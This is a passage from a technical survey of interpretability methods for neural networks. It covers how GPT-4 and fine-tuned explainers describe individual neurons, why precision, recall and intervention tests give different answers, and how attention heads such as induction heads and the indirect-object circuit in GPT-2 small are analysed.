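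Bills and colleagues applied this procedure to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. OpenAI reports that just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. A correlation of 0.8 means that the simulated values, once rescaled, account for 64% of the variance in the real ones. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* counts 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, above 0.7, and Choi and colleagues give the average score as 0.151. The high-scoring neurons were not the most useful ones. OpenAI calls most of them "not very interesting", and Lee and colleagues found that the best 1,000 were mostly in early layers. Even high scores are unreliable, since *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that explanations in the top 0.6% were far from faithful.

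The method also worked worse when GPT-4 was explaining neurons in larger models. Atkinson and Feucht write that scores "plummet" as the model being explained grows. OpenAI suggests that later layers may be harder to explain, and scores did fall with depth. Lee and colleagues point out that a score can be low because the neuron has no simple function or because the method missed the one it has. Either could explain the drop with model size.

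Lee and colleagues' experiments suggest that the explainer was only part of the problem. The original prompt listed every token with its value, which made the text hard to follow. They replaced that list with the plain excerpt and a list of its most active tokens, which cut the prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With the weaker GPT-3.5 as explainer, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. GPT-4 averaged about 0.12 with either prompt, so the new prompt brought GPT-3.5 to about the same level, though both scores were low.

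OpenAI lists several changes that raised scores. One was having GPT-4 suggest possible counterexamples, then revise its explanation after seeing the neuron's actual activations on them. Using a more capable model to write the explanations also helped on average, though even GPT-4 did worse than people. Training the subject model with a different activation function raised scores too.

Bills and colleagues also searched for better units than neurons. They started from a random direction in activation space, then alternated between having GPT-4 explain the direction and adjusting it to fit the simulated values more closely. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This shows that the layer contains directions that are easy to describe. However, because the search optimised the same score used to judge the directions, the result does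 not show that the model uses them.

A correlation cannot show whether an explanation captures the part of the neuron's activity that affects the output. To measure this, Bills and colleagues replaced the neuron's real values with the simulated ones and compared the model's output with the original:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

D is the average distance between the altered and original next-token probabilities, measured as Jensen–Shannon divergence. For D(mean), Bills and colleagues held the neuron at its average value. A score of 1 means the simulated values leave the output unchanged, and 0 means they do no better than the average value. Calculating the score takes a lot of compute, so they mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

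### Fine-tuned explainers for Llama 3.1 8B

In 2024 Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, published descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, with separate descriptions for positive and negative values. They kept the explain-and-simulate design but greatly reduced the compute the simulator needs by fine-tuning a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to predict a neuron's value at every token directly.

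A cheap simulator made it possible to score many candidate descriptions per neuron and keep the best. For one neuron in the last layer, five attempts scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The highest-scoring description listed fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", while one of the others was about references to official documentation. Choi and colleagues generated 50 candidates for each of 2,000 neurons with the small OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini, then fine-tuned it to produce the highest-scoring descriptions from the top examples. For the published descriptions, they took the best of 25 attempts from the fine-tuned model. The whole project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

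One of the researchers also wrote descriptions for 100 random neurons. On new text, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. The automated method had two advantages in this comparison. The explainer tried 25 descriptions per neuron, while the researcher tried about three, and the simulator had been trained on descriptions by a similar explainer. When Choi and colleagues scored both sets with an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B model instead, the averages fell to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones, which shows how much the score depends on the simulator.

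For this reason, the improvement over the 0.151 for GPT-2 XL is weak evidence that Llama's neurons are easier to understand. The simulator, subject model and text all differed, and the test sets consisted mostly of top examples, 20 for every five random passages. Comparing layers of the same model is safer. Llama's average scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again, so scores do not always decline with depth as they did in GPT-2 XL. In several layers, including 14 to 18, the scores formed two clusters, which suggests that the method describes some neurons well and largely fails on others.

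### Several descriptions for one neuron

Many neurons have several meanings, so *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) produces a set of descriptions for each neuron instead of one. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, writes long draft explanations from the top examples and splits them into single conditions, such as "activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". An embedding model turns each condition into a vector, a clustering algorithm groups similar vectors, and the most central condition in each group becomes a description. GPT-4o then revises each description for up to five rounds, writing eight versions per round and keeping the one that scores highest with a fine-tuned simulator.

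Liu and colleagues tested this on four layers in each of three models. In each layer they took the 200 neurons that were active most often, and these may not be typical. They scored only one baseline, which was their own method without the revision rounds. The table gives the range of average scores across the four layers and the range of the average number of meanings per neuron.

| Model | Without revision | With revision | Meanings per neuron |
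|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 | 4.5–5.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 | 2.3–2.4 |

Revision raised the score by about 0.05 in Llama and by 0.06 to 0.10 in the other two. Some of this gain may come from selection, since the scores appear to use the same validation data that guided the revisions. Choi and colleagues, who also picked descriptions by score, found that results on validation and fresh test data differed by 0.04 on average. A difference that large could explain most of the gain in Llama, but not the gain of about 0.10 in Qwen.

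The number of meanings is less reliable, because the method groups sentences that GPT-4o wrote rather than the texts that activated the neuron. In the first draft of one worked example, neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama is described as activating on words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the six final descriptions mentions calculation. Two of the six are about the start of a code comment. Another is about empty double curly brackets, which are probably the marks that the prompt puts around active tokens rather than part of the text.

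Liu and colleagues compare their results with Choi and colleagues' method only through examples. For another neuron in layer 5 of Llama, the older method gives a single description: the names of certain US cities, such as Corvallis, Stillwater and Rolla, often near a mention of a university. *NeuronScope* gives three: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and any populated place in the world. These look like one meaning at three levels of generality, and the older description is more informative.

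*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* avoids this problem by separating meanings in the weights, before any language model writes a description. Its method, ROTATE, starts from one of a neuron's weight vectors w and searches for a rotated version v that affects few tokens strongly but stays close to w. It does so by minimising

L = −λ log(1 + Kurt(vU)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

where Kurt is kurtosis, cos is cosine similarity and λ sets the balance between the two aims. The method then masks the tokens that v affects most and searches again, up to 50 times per weight vector. Each result is a "vocabulary channel", a candidate for one of the neuron's meanings.

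The search uses no text, but a language model then describes each channel from its top 50 tokens and the texts that activate it most. To test a description, another language model wrote texts that matched it and texts that did not, and the channel passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more. Average pass rates ranged from 0.46 to 0.71 across two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. SAE features, used in place of channels, reached 0.33 to 0.49, and the random baseline reached 0.17 to 0.25.

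When the paper combined the channel descriptions into one description per neuron, these won two to three times as often as those from Choi and colleagues' method. The extra information from output tokens, which the older method does not use, could explain some of this advantage, but separating the meanings first probably helps too. The combined descriptions won by a similar margin against a baseline that had both the top examples and the neuron's own token list.

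## Testing whether the description is true

Describing a neuron with a phrase such as "days of the week" could mean that the neuron is active whenever a day of the week appears, that it is active on nothing else, or that the model uses it to handle days of the week. Any one of these can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own test.

### Recall, precision and intervention

Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the neuron is active. To measure it, a researcher collects or writes texts that contain the concept and records the neuron's activation on them. Precision is the share of the neuron's activity that falls on the concept. To measure it, the researcher takes tokens on which the neuron is active, including weakly active ones, and counts how many are instances of the concept.

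recall = P(neuron active | concept present)
precision = P(concept present | neuron active)

Some papers swap the two names because they treat the description as a prediction about the neuron. All figures below follow the definitions above.

Neither number measures whether the model uses the neuron. To test that, the researcher has to intervene by changing the neuron's value and checking whether the output changes as the description predicts. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) similarly notes that explanations of a neuron's effect on the output need different tests from explanations of what activates it.

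Top examples are especially misleading about precision, because most concepts are rare. Suppose a concept occurs on 1 token in 1,000, and a neuron fires on 90% of those tokens and on 0.5% of all others. In a million tokens, it fires on 900 of the 1,000 concept tokens and on 4,995 of the remaining 999,000. Its precision, the share of its firings that fall on the concept, is 900/5,895, or about 15%, even though it is 180 times as likely to fire on a concept token as on any other. If its strongest activations all fall on the concept, the top 100 examples will include none of the other firings. To reach 90% precision while still firing on 90% of concept tokens, it could fire on only about 1 in 10,000 of the other tokens.

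A test that measures only precision or only recall can also favour the wrong description. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active on pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the dogs and the cat. The last column gives Bau and colleagues' score, which is the number of images that both activate the neuron and fit the description, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

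| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

If a neuron responds to pets, recall cannot distinguish the correct description, "pet", from the narrower "dog", and precision cannot distinguish it from the broader "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues tested scoring methods for these two flaws on both image and language models. They removed half of a correct concept's labels at random, or added extra ones, and checked whether the score fell. Only five of 18 methods passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and the area under the precision–recall curve. Correlation failed when they computed it on a mixture of top-activating and random examples, which is how Bills and colleagues scored GPT-4's explanations.

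AUC, another common measure, also failed. It is the probability that a random concept token has a higher value than a random other token, with ties counted as half. If the neuron in the base-rate example is either on or off, its AUC is (0.9 + 0.995)/2, or about 0.95, even though its precision is 15%. AUC doesn't depend on how rare the concept is, so it can be high even when most of the neuron's activations are false alarms.

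The choice of test texts matters as much as the score. In the generated-text test from *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, the 40 texts that should not activate the neuron had to be "completely unrelated to the feature". This reasonably tests whether the concept activates the neuron, but a neuron that responds to both months and days of the week could easily pass as a neuron for days. Catching that error would require texts about closely related concepts, such as months. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes a similar approach for image models, which constructs inputs from a hypothesised concept and observes how the neuron's activation changes.

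### One neuron in four collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the apparent meaning of a coordinate can depend on which dataset is searched for examples. BERT is a Google language model that represents text as vectors. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through it from four sources: questions on the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They represented each sentence by the 768 numbers that the last layer produces at a special marker token. They then picked coordinates at random from these 768 and, for each one, found the ten sentences with the highest values in each source.

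Coordinate 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each source. Its top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, they described events and began with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940". In the novels, they described a character taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

To see how common this was, two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets of top examples for single coordinates, but in only 4 of the 29 sets of random sentences. Across the four sources, coordinates averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. Random directions gave much the same result as single coordinates, with patterns in 27 of 33 sets.

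One of the three explanations Bolukbasi and colleagues give is that each source covers only a narrow part of the language. A simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's source from its vector, so the top sentences in different sources come from different regions of the space. The range of the top ten values in one source overlapped with the range in another only 38% of the time, so a top example in one source could be far from the coordinate's overall maximum.

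They also found that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top sentences along almost any direction may share a topic, as with the images in Szegedy and colleagues' test. Their evidence is that the distances among the top sentences were more like the distances from each top sentence to its nearest neighbours in sets where annotators had found a pattern. The third explanation is human error, since the rate at which annotators found patterns ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction.

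The study found some consistent relationships between BERT's coordinates and words. For 1.9% of the coordinate-word pairs tested, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the coordinate's value rose, in all four sources. If the sources were independent, chance would produce this in fewer than one in a million pairs. So the study does not show that all directions in BERT are meaningless, but top examples are not a reliable way to find these relationships.

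This study examined entries of the last layer's output, not MLP neurons. No elementwise nonlinearity distinguishes these entries from other directions, so the study is better evidence against relying on top examples than against using neurons as units of analysis. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons tied to predicting one particular next token may avoid the problem because they are more likely to behave consistently across contexts. Its examples for each neuron came from at least two parts of the Pile, a varied collection of text, which makes a consistent pattern more convincing. The paper acknowledges that a neuron could still reach its maximum in only one kind of text.

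### Testing GPT-4's most confident explanations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested MLP neurons directly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They counted about 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 explanations had scored at least 0.8, more than OpenAI did, and sampled 300 of them.

The recall test used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put each one in a sentence. The precision test searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether that text fitted the explanation. A manual check found over 95% of the generated sentences valid. Average recall was 0.64 and average precision was 0.50, for an F1 score of 0.56. The explanations were clearly better than chance, since pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 score of zero. But on average, half of the text that activated a neuron did not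 fit its explanation. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

Huang and colleagues show how explanations with such errors can still get a high score from GPT-4. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score uses five top excerpts and five random ones. If "2001" occurs in one excerpt in 1,000, there is a 0.5% chance that any of the random excerpts contains it. The explanation can therefore get a perfect score while its recall is 50%. Among the 300 explanations, the correlation between GPT-4's score and the F1 score was −0.1. This is limited evidence that the two are unrelated, because GPT-4's scores were all between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little room for a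 correlation to appear.

Their intervention test was harder to pass. In one example, the prompt is "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents the year, giving it the value it has when the prompt mentions 2000 should make the model answer 2001. They made such swaps in tasks involving numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, such as converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. For each task, they ranked neurons by how well GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept, then swapped the top 1%, the top 6% and so on, up to the whole layer.

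On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen by their explanations had no more effect than swapping neurons chosen at random. Number neurons did somewhat better. Choosing neurons whose activations correlated with the concept on the test inputs worked much better than both methods. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping every neuron. So some neurons in GPT-2 XL did carry the concepts, but the explanations mostly failed to identify them. Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted.

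Single neurons can have such effects in other models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested three small models on questions that require two facts, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the values they had on a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step (here, France). The models then began their answers with the intermediate step in 26 of 32 cases. Twelve random neurons never produced this change. In 28 cases, changing all 12 selected neurons made the model rank the intermediate step above the correct answer, and in eight of those, changing a single neuron was enough.

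These neurons were not selected by description, so the result doesn't validate any explanation of them. Part of the effect may also be disruption, since values from an unrelated two-fact question made the model much less confident in the correct answer too.

Another experiment by Yavuz shows why the replacement value matters. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals also changed almost nothing. Their activations were nearly constant, differing from their average by about 0.12 when their typical size was 2.53. The model's preference depended on those neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried information about the particular city. Zeroing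 alone would have looked like good evidence that they represent facts about capitals. An intervention that tests a description should therefore use a value the neuron takes when the concept is different or absent, because zero may be a value it never takes.

### Selective units that the network can do without

A neuron can also respond almost exclusively to one concept and still have little effect when removed. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied this in three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes) and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. For each unit they calculated

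selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average over the other classes. Averages of 4 and 1 give a selectivity of 0.6. A unit that is active for only one class has a selectivity of 1.

They then set each unit to zero and measured the increase in loss on test images. If the networks relied most on their selective units, removing those units should have increased the loss the most. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and the increase in loss was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the less selective units tended to matter more. Nearly all of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later ones. Removing selective units from the ResNet-50 was no more harmful than removing others.

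This doesn't show that descriptions of selective units are false. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for whole classes and caution that the result may not extend to features. A unit that detects fur would help with many animals, so it could be important and easy to describe but not very selective for any one class. Averaging over all images also hides specialised effects. If removing a unit made a network fail on every image of one ImageNet class, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. Averaging can't fully explain the CIFAR-10 result, though, because each class makes up a tenth of those images.

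Redundancy is another possible reason. If two units detect the same thing, removing either one may do no harm. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites a study that removed several units together and found signs that selectivity was beneficial. It also cites work by Ukita in which removing units selective for the orientation of edges did more damage than removing less selective ones. In language models, other attention heads can compensate when a researcher removes one.

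Ablating a unit after training also cannot show whether the network needed it to learn. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that the network learned with the unit present, so Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training loss that controls how selective units become. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity in image classifiers was important for learning during the first passes through the training data. A selective unit could therefore help a network learn and then become less important.

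### Neurons compared with principal components

Even a set of accurate descriptions may cover only a small part of what a layer does. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared neurons with principal components, which are perpendicular directions, each chosen to capture as much of the remaining variance in the activations as possible. In the first fully connected layer of the image classifier AlexNet, it took 2,782 neurons to account for 80% of the variance, but only 42 principal components.

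The first 42 principal components were guaranteed to capture at least as much variance as any 42 neurons, because no set of 42 perpendicular directions can capture more. But the size of the gap shows that activity in the layer is strongly correlated across neurons. Dey and colleagues also removed directions one at a time, from highest variance to lowest. In most layers, removing principal components reduced accuracy faster than removing neurons. They then showed 22 people pairs of image sequences. In each pair, one sequence was ordered from low to high values of a neuron or component, and the other was in random order. The participants identified the ordered sequence more often for principal components than for neurons.

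This is good evidence that a few neurons give an incomplete account of AlexNet, but looking for high variance is a poor way to find rare concepts. A language-model neuron that takes the value 3 on one token in 1,000 and zero on the rest has a variance of only about 0.009. It could detect something important perfectly and still contribute almost nothing to the leading principal components. Principal components are therefore better suited to summarising a layer than to finding everything it represents.

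### Matching the evidence to the claim

Some of these criticisms apply to broader claims than the original researchers made. Bills and colleagues said that an explanation scoring above 0.8 accounted for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. Huang and colleagues counted a neuron as active at any value above zero, so an explanation could fail their test and still be right about the highest activations.

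The neuron with 15% precision shows how this can happen. Suppose its activation exceeds some higher threshold on half of the concept tokens and on one in 20,000 of the others. In a million tokens, that gives 500 correct detections and about 50 false ones, a precision of 91%. This supports the claim that values above the threshold almost always indicate the concept, but not the broader claim that the neuron detects the concept. The description has to state the threshold, though, and recall falls from 90% to 50%. Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of top activations with the full range is a reason to expect this pattern in language models.

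Explaining a neuron's full range of activations may require a different kind of description. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) proposes describing a neuron as a weighted combination of concepts. These combinations scored more than three times as high as earlier explanations in tests that simulated a neuron's activations from its description.

The evidence should match the strength of the claim:

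| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| High values indicate the concept | Precision above a stated threshold, on new text from several sources |
| The neuron is active whenever the concept appears | Recall on varied examples chosen without looking at the neuron's activations |
| The neuron is active only on the concept | Precision over the full range, with the concept at its natural frequency |
| The model uses the neuron for the concept | Swapping in values from other inputs changes the output as predicted, and the same swap in random neurons does not |
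| The model depends on this neuron for an ability | Removing it damages that ability clearly more than removing comparable neurons |
| The described neurons account for the layer's role in a task | Performance survives when all the layer's other neurons take values from unrelated inputs |

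## Inspecting attention heads one at a time

OpenAI's GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons but only 144 attention heads, so one person can look at every head. Researchers also know in advance that a head copies information from some tokens to others. To interpret one, they have to find out which tokens it attends to, what it copies, and how the copied information changes the model's output.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

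The outputs of a layer's heads add up, and Elhage and colleagues showed that the calculation inside each head splits into two parts. Let x_j be the vector that the head receives at position j. Leaving out position encoding and a constant scale factor, the head's output at position i is

h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V

and its attention pattern is

A_ij = softmax_j(x_iᵀ W_QK x_j), where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

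The QK matrix determines how much position i attends to position j, and the OV matrix determines what the head writes at position i. Both are products of the head's weight matrices, and working with them avoids the arbitrary axes inside the head.

The vectors inside a head often have 64 or 128 entries, far fewer than the residual stream, so a head can copy only a small part of the information at a position. Two heads in the same layer can copy entirely different parts.

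Because the QK and OV matrices act separately, a head can make wrong continuations more likely along with right ones. Suppose a head in a one-layer model helps to predict both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Its QK matrix makes "in" and "at" attend to an earlier "keep", and its OV matrix raises the scores of "mind" and "bay" whenever a token attends to "keep". The OV matrix raises both scores whichever word attended, so the head also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

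### Three ways to examine a head

The simplest tool is the attention pattern, usually drawn as a grid with one row for each attending token. A raw pattern can mislead because many heads put most of their weight on the first token when nothing matches. That token's value vector tends to be short, so the head moves little information from it. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the length of the corresponding value vector. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 then counts for 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 counts for 0.5.

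Even a weighted pattern shows only which positions a head copied from. After the first layer, the vector at a position may contain information that earlier heads brought from elsewhere, so a head that attends to a word may be reading information about other words. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) cites evidence that people can deliberately manipulate explanations based on attention patterns. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recommends using patterns to form hypotheses and then testing them by ablation or similar methods.

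Direct logit attribution measures how a head's output changes the model's final token scores, or logits. It is the same calculation as for a neuron's output weights. If f is the head's output at the last token, U is the final matrix and RMS is the size of the final residual stream, which the model divides by, then

direct effect = fU / RMS

Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. A head that adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" and 0.5 to that of "John" raises "Mary" relative to "John" by 1.5. One run of the model is enough to calculate this for every head, but the result leaves out any effect the head has through later layers.

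Activation patching includes those indirect effects. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one head's output from the first run into the second, and lets the later layers recompute. The resulting change in the logits is the head's total effect. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching, a variant that passes the copied value only along chosen routes, such as from one head to the queries of another.

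### Induction heads

Consider a text with the tokens A B … A, such as "Harry Potter" followed later by "Harry". A good prediction for the next token is B. In two-layer transformers without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues traced this prediction to two kinds of head:

1. At B, a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and writes information about A into the residual stream.
2. At the second A, an induction head in the second layer has a query that matches positions whose previous token was A, so it attends to B.
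3. The induction head's OV matrix copies B, which raises the logit of B as the next token.

Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the first head's output changes the second head's keys. A one-layer model cannot do this because it has no earlier head. Most heads in their one-layer model (10 out of 12, by one measure) also copied tokens, but only to places where the token was plausible in general. They could not use information about how the token had appeared earlier in the same text.

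To test the explanation, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right positions. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because random tokens have none of the usual patterns of language and so are very different from the text on which the researchers had found the heads.

They also checked the weights. A matrix that copies tokens should turn some combinations of tokens into positive multiples of themselves, which means it has positive eigenvalues. The OV matrices of the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues, and so did their QK matrices when combined with the previous-token head. This evidence is weaker, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some of the tokens it receives.

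An induction head's attention pattern only partly explains how the head works. The pattern shows that the head attends to B, but the match depends on information about A that another head wrote at B's position. Someone who studied the induction head alone could describe what it does but not how it finds the right token.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues studied a larger group of heads in GPT-2 small, a model trained on ordinary text. The model predicted the next word after openings like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It gave the correct name, here "Mary", a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of more than 100,000 examples. The average logit difference between the two names was 3.56.

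They explained this behaviour with 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes:

| Class | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | attend from the second "John" to the first and signal a repeated name |
| Induction heads | produce the same signal by attending from the second "John" to the token after the first |
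| S-inhibition heads | attend from the last token to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name movers | attend from the last token to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | lower the logits of the names they attend to |
| Backup name movers | take over from the name movers when a researcher removes them |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first used path patching to find the heads with the largest direct effect on the logits. This involved replacing each head's output with the one it produced on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 clearly pushed the model's output towards the correct name, and on average they placed 0.59 of their attention on that name.

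This suggested that the heads copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, multiplied it by each head's OV matrix and converted the result into logits. For these heads, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then repeated the path patching to find which heads affected the name movers' queries, and found the four S-inhibition heads.

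A general description of an attention head may not predict its role in a particular task. For example, an induction head normally raises the logit of the token it attends to. The induction heads here attend as expected, but their output helps later heads exclude "John".

The circuit is also incomplete. It failed Wang and colleagues' hardest test, which compared it with the full model after they removed further parts from both. They left the MLP layers in place throughout. Removing any one MLP usually did little damage, but the model could not do the task when they removed all the MLPs after the first layer together. The 26 heads therefore explain how names move between positions, but not what the MLPs contribute.

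### Multiple-choice questions in a 70-billion-parameter model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied the same tools to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads. The test questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, which the model answers with A, B, C or D. The study covered how the model finds the letter that matches the right answer, but not how it determines which answer is right. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla could not find the matching letter. It chose the right one 26% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, compared with 68% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

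For each head and MLP layer, the researchers calculated the direct effect on the correct letter's logit, minus the average effect on all four letters. Components that raise all four logits equally therefore score zero. These components may detect that the answer should be a letter. When the effects were averaged over 128 questions from six topics, 45 of the 5,200 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the summed positive effect.

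To check the result, Lieberum and colleagues copied the outputs of all 45 components from a run on one question into a run on another. This recovered most of the accuracy on the first question's correct letter, so the selected components carried the answer.

They grouped the heads by their value-weighted attention patterns, although the boundaries between groups were not sharp:

- Correct-letter heads attend from the last token to the letter of the correct answer.
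- Uniform heads attend about equally to all four letters.
- Single-letter heads mostly attend to the same letter whatever the answer is.
- Amplification heads attend to the last few tokens and may strengthen information that is already there.

Each letter comes before the text of its answer, and a token cannot receive information from later tokens, so the vector at "B" cannot contain information about whether B's answer is right. The correct-letter heads must get that information from somewhere else, and one head in layer 24 seems to supply it. This head attends from the last token to the text of the correct answer, and its output changes the queries of the correct-letter heads. Most of its effect is indirect, so it stood out much more in activation patching than in direct logit attribution.

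#### What the correct-letter heads compute

Lieberum and colleagues next asked what information these heads use. They split each query and key into its average over the dataset (μ) and the difference from that average (δ), which divides the attention score into four terms:

q·k = q_μ·k_μ + q_δ·k_μ + q_μ·k_δ + q_δ·k_δ

Only the last term contained much information about which letter was correct. The three directions of greatest variation captured roughly 65–80% of the variance in the queries and keys, and 80–90% in the values. On ordinary questions, reducing the queries, keys and values to these few dimensions barely changed the heads' direct effect. Patching in attention computed from the reduced queries and keys had the same effect as patching in attention computed from the full ones.

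The keys formed four clusters, one for each letter, at the corners of a tetrahedron. Any four centres span at most three dimensions once their average is removed, so finding three dimensions tells us little about what the clusters represent. It is more informative that the heads still worked on these questions without the remaining dimensions.

One possible explanation was that the queries and keys represent "the Nth item in a list", while the values represent the letter itself. Lieberum and colleagues tested this by changing the prompts. Changing the punctuation between the answers or removing the introduction made no significant difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the three-dimensional queries and keys recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The keys still pointed in similar directions, but the differences between them were smaller. So the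 heads use something like position in a list, along with something specific to the letters A to D.

Numbered answers were a less useful test. Chinchilla did poorly on them even without any intervention, and the correct-letter heads did not seem to contribute.

Lieberum and colleagues also wrote a few lines of pseudocode for a correct-letter head, with variables named for item numbers and token identities. They warn that these names are only a first approximation. For example, the code would not reliably predict what happens with labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

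The methods for locating important heads therefore worked in a model about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small, but the explanation of what those heads compute only partly held when the inputs changed. This does not show that larger models are harder to explain, because earlier studies had focused mostly on which components matter and less on predicting their behaviour on new inputs, and the smaller Chinchilla models could not do the task. Nanda, a co-author of the study, guesses that such explanations are messy at every size. He also says the work took many months of manual effort, which makes it hard to repeat for many behaviours.

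### When other components compensate

Removing an important head may barely change the output if another component takes over, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". If a researcher removes it and backup heads add an extra 2, the difference falls by only 1. Ranking heads by the total effect of removing them would place this head below another that adds 1.5 and has no backup, even though this head contributes twice as much when the model runs normally.

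McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated a whole attention layer while a language model recalled facts, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious reason for a model to learn backups. The cause of the effect is therefore less clear.

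McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers reduce the logit of the most likely token. This could hide part of a head's effect even without a backup head, because removing a head that raises the correct logit may also remove some of a later MLP's reduction of it. A similar process might explain why the two components with the largest direct effects in Chinchilla had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that later layers may weaken logits that are too strong, but they did not test this.

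Direct effects are therefore better for finding which heads contribute to the output in a normal run. Ablation is better for finding what the model needs, but researchers may have to remove the main heads and their backups together to show that it needs a certain function.

### One head with several jobs, one job across several heads

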